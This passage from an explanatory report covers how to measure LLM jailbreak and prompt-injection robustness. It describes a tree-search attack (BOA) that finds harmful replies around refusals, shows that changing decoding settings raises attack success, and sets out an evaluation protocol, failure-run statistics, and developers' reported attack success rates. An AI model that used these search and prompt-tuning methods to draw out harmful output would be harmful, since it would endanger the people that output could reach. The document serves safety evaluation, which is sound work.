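L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens of the model's replies, estimated from harmless prompts, and ε is normally 0.0001. At that value, a harmful reply counts if it is at least one ten-thousandth as likely as a typical reply of the same length.

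Their program, BOA, begins by sampling 10 ordinary replies. If none of them is harmful, it explores the tree of possible replies:

1. It extends a partial reply in several different ways.
2. A judge model rates how close the extended versions are to a harmful answer.
3. The search continues from the partial reply with the best rating, and drops any branch that falls below the cut-off.

The program ignores probability when it picks among the allowed tokens for the first 20 tokens, where refusals usually begin, because otherwise it would keep finding the same refusals. The search stops after 10 minutes per prompt.

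On 128 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B with its default settings, BOA found a harmful reply to 24%, compared with 12% for ordinary sampling that processed the same number of tokens. On seven other models, its advantage was 2 to 7 percentage points. Greedy tests can also miss many harmful replies. On Qwen 3, prompts from the tree-search attack TAP succeeded 13% of the time with greedy decoding, but BOA found harmful replies to 47% of them.

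The results support the earlier arithmetic on truncated sampling, in which top-k offered less protection than top-p. Llama's default decoder uses top-p with a threshold of 0.9. When Lin and colleagues switched to top-k with k set to 5, 10 or 20, BOA found harmful replies to more than 90% of the requests. For 30 of the 128 requests, the search failed under the default settings but succeeded under every alternative they tried. An evaluator who tested only the default decoder would have learned little about the model's safety under another one.

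A harmful reply found this way may be too unlikely for a user ever to see. Lin and colleagues describe ε = 0.0001 as matching a jailbreak that appears once in 10,000 replies, but ε is relative to the probability of one typical reply, which is already tiny. If a typical reply has 100 tokens with a probability of 90% each, its total probability is about 0.003%, and a reply at the cut-off would come up once in about 380 million draws. The search also considers each reply separately, whereas p is the total probability of all harmful replies, which could be large even if every individual reply were below the cut-off.

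A search that finds no harmful reply proves little, because it may have run out of time. On Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found harmful replies to 31 requests, ran out of time on 89, and covered everything above the cut-off without finding one for only 8. The choice of judge is another weakness, because Lin and colleagues picked the judge model that led to the most discoveries in a trial, which would also favour a judge that wrongly flags harmless replies. BOA is most useful for finding failures that sampling has missed, especially on open-weight models, where attackers could run the same search.

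### A protocol for testing a setting

Anyone who wants to credit a decoding setting with robustness should take the following steps:

1. State who controls the settings and what the attacker can see. A setting can't protect a model from someone who can change it. If users can choose among several settings, the result that matters is the one for the weakest setting. If the provider also runs safety classifiers, the evaluation should give results with and without them, or the setting may get credit for their work.

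2. Plot ASR@k with and without the setting, at equal cost to the attacker. A single value of k can't distinguish lasting protection from delay. The attacker should search for new prompts under each setting, because a prompt tuned for the old one may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness. For a hosted model, cost can mean the number of queries. For an open model, it should include the computation that the attacker spends on the search.

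3. Attack the average over the setting's randomness. The attacker should choose prompts by how often they succeed over many sampled replies, as EOT does for images. If the defence also draws its settings at random or alters the prompt, the average has to cover those choices too.

4. Test a deterministic version with the random seed fixed. If it resists attack equally well, the randomness contributes nothing. The attacker should change the prompt slightly on each attempt, because a fixed seed stops someone who resends identical text.

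5. Look for signs that the attack is weak. It should break the model easily when the setting is off, succeed more often as its budget grows, and do at least as well as handwritten prompts and prompts borrowed from other models. People who know how the defence works should also try to beat it.

6. Measure usefulness on harmless requests of similar length and difficulty. A setting that produces gibberish or refuses everything will score well on the other steps.

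7. Report confidence intervals, and read a sample of the flagged replies. The intervals should reflect the number of different requests, since thousands of replies to the same 50 requests say little about a fifty-first.

The results can then separate several outcomes that look alike when k = 1:

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The two curves come together as k grows | The setting delays attackers |
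| The curves stay apart for repeated prompts but meet for altered ones | The setting stops only exact repetition |
| The curves stay apart, and the deterministic version does equally well | The protection is real but doesn't come from randomness |
| Harmful and useful answers decline together | The setting has damaged the model |

"Stay apart" can only mean as far as the test went. If the evaluation stops at 100 attempts, the curves might meet at 10,000.

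### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose that an attack fails 300 times in a row. If its true chance of success were 1% per attempt, the probability of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 1%. At that rate, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The 300 failures are therefore compatible with a model that an attacker could probably break within 100 attempts.

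The same calculation for other numbers of failures gives:

| Failures in a row | p could still be | Chance of success within 100 further tries |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

To show that an attacker has at most a 10% chance of succeeding within k tries, an evaluator needs about 28 times k failed attempts and no successes. For an attacker with 100 tries, that means about 2,800 failed attempts.

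The table assumes that p is the same on every attempt. If the 300 failures came from 300 different requests, tried once each, the bound applies to the average p. The 63% is then the worst case, which occurs when all requests are equally hard.

Failed attacks, however many, provide no evidence about attacks that nobody tried. Willison makes this point about the 6,000 failed emails described earlier and still advises against using an agent where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

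### What developers report

Some developers now publish success rates by number of attempts, mostly for prompt injection. VentureBeat compared the safety documents that four companies had published by late May 2026:

| Developer and model | Where it tested prompt injection | Attempts reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | 1, 10 and 100 on one test, 1 and 200 on others |
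| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connections to outside services | A single score |
| Google, Gemini 3.x | No published results | None |
| Meta, Llama | Simulated agent tasks | A single attempt level |

OpenAI's test used known attacks, the kind of evaluation that Nasr and colleagues found most misleading. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's later results, attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely worked directly through chat but succeeded more often through tools and outside content. A single overall score would hide that difference.

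Anthropic's reports come closest to following the second step of the protocol. They show that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had a 4.7% success rate with one attempt and 63% with 100 attempts. Readers would have seen only the lower figure if the reports had left out repeated attempts. The report on Opus 4.6 also gave rates with and without safeguards, so readers can see how much the safeguards add.

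The figures for later models are much lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 on a test by Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the document.

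Fifteen attempts are still few. If every case were equally hard, a 2.0% rate after 15 attempts would grow to 74% after 1,000. If a few cases were very easy and the rest impossible, it would stay at 2.0%. Only measuring the rate over more attempts, or counting successes on each case, can narrow that range.

The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the calculation above, the same attacks could work in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. That rate would be very good for one user's browser, but an agent that visits millions of pages could encounter many successful attacks.

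Government bodies have taken part in larger tests. Gray Swan's public contest drew 464 people, who made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, according to Dziemian (2026). NIST, the US standards agency, says its AI centre, CAISI, helped to analyse the data with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Every model was hijacked at least once, but the success rates for individual models are more informative. The models faced about 21,000 attempts each on average, and with that many tries, even a 0.014% chance of success per attempt gives a 95% chance of at least one success.

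All these figures describe a complete system under one configuration, so they can't show how much its decoding settings contribute to its robustness. A provider would have to repeat the tests with different settings, which outside researchers can't do when the settings are locked.

One published comparison shows why it would be worth measuring how a setting affects attack success. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in tests by Cisco, a networking and security company, multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.3% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 43.5% with it on. Cisco's researchers found no sign of this difference in the public benchmarks or model cards they reviewed. They asked developers to publish the safety effects of such options, including temperature.

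### The cost of testing, and attackers who can't retry

Under this protocol, measuring ASR@1000 directly on 200 requests, with and without the setting, takes 400,000 replies per attack, and a person or a program has to judge each one.

Forecasting with the method from Feng and colleagues reduces the number of attempts to about 100 per request, or 40,000 replies in this example. In their simulations with 159 requests, 50 attempts per request gave estimates nearly as precise as 1,000 did. However, the simulated data followed the assumed Beta distribution exactly, so more attempts may be needed with real data. The method also works when some requests get more attempts than others, so an evaluator can stop early on the easy ones.

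The forecast has to use replies collected under the real attack. Halder and colleagues found that an adversarial prompt can change the shape of the curve, so extending a curve from plain requests could badly underestimate the risk. Searching for those prompts will often take more computation than sampling. A 250-step GCG search takes as much computation per request as generating 23,000 replies, far more than drawing 1,000 samples.

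Human testing is harder to do cheaply. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues offered about $500 in prizes per challenge, not counting the cost of running the models. They recommend that researchers without such a budget spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, then release it in a form that other people can easily attack. Designers often know best where the weaknesses are but have the least reason to want to find them, so releasing the defence seems more important.

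Real attackers often can't make 1,000 attempts. A provider may ban them, or they may have only one chance with an instruction hidden in an email. A full curve covers these cases too, since anyone who expects a single attempt can look up ASR@1.

But the value at k = 1 can mislead if the attacker has practised elsewhere. Suppose an unprepared prompt works 2% of the time, but someone who buys access to the same product can use 100 private queries to find one that works 50% of the time. Their first attempt on the victim then has a 50% chance of success. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, successful searches typically took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. An evaluation should therefore report how many queries the attacker is allowed for practice and how many on the real target.

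If a provider relies on bans or rate limits, the value of a lower p depends on them, so the provider needs to test them too, including against someone with several accounts.

Nasr and colleagues take a stricter view of delay. They assume an attacker with plenty of computation, and argue that a defence isn't secure in the sense that encryption is if a cluster of ordinary AI chips can break it within a day. That standard is reasonable for calling a model robust, but too strict for deciding whether to use a setting that takes almost no resources to use. They themselves still consider the classifiers they defeated useful against unsophisticated attackers. A provider could adopt a decoding setting on the same grounds, as long as it reports how many extra attempts an attacker needs and doesn't describe the delay as immunity.
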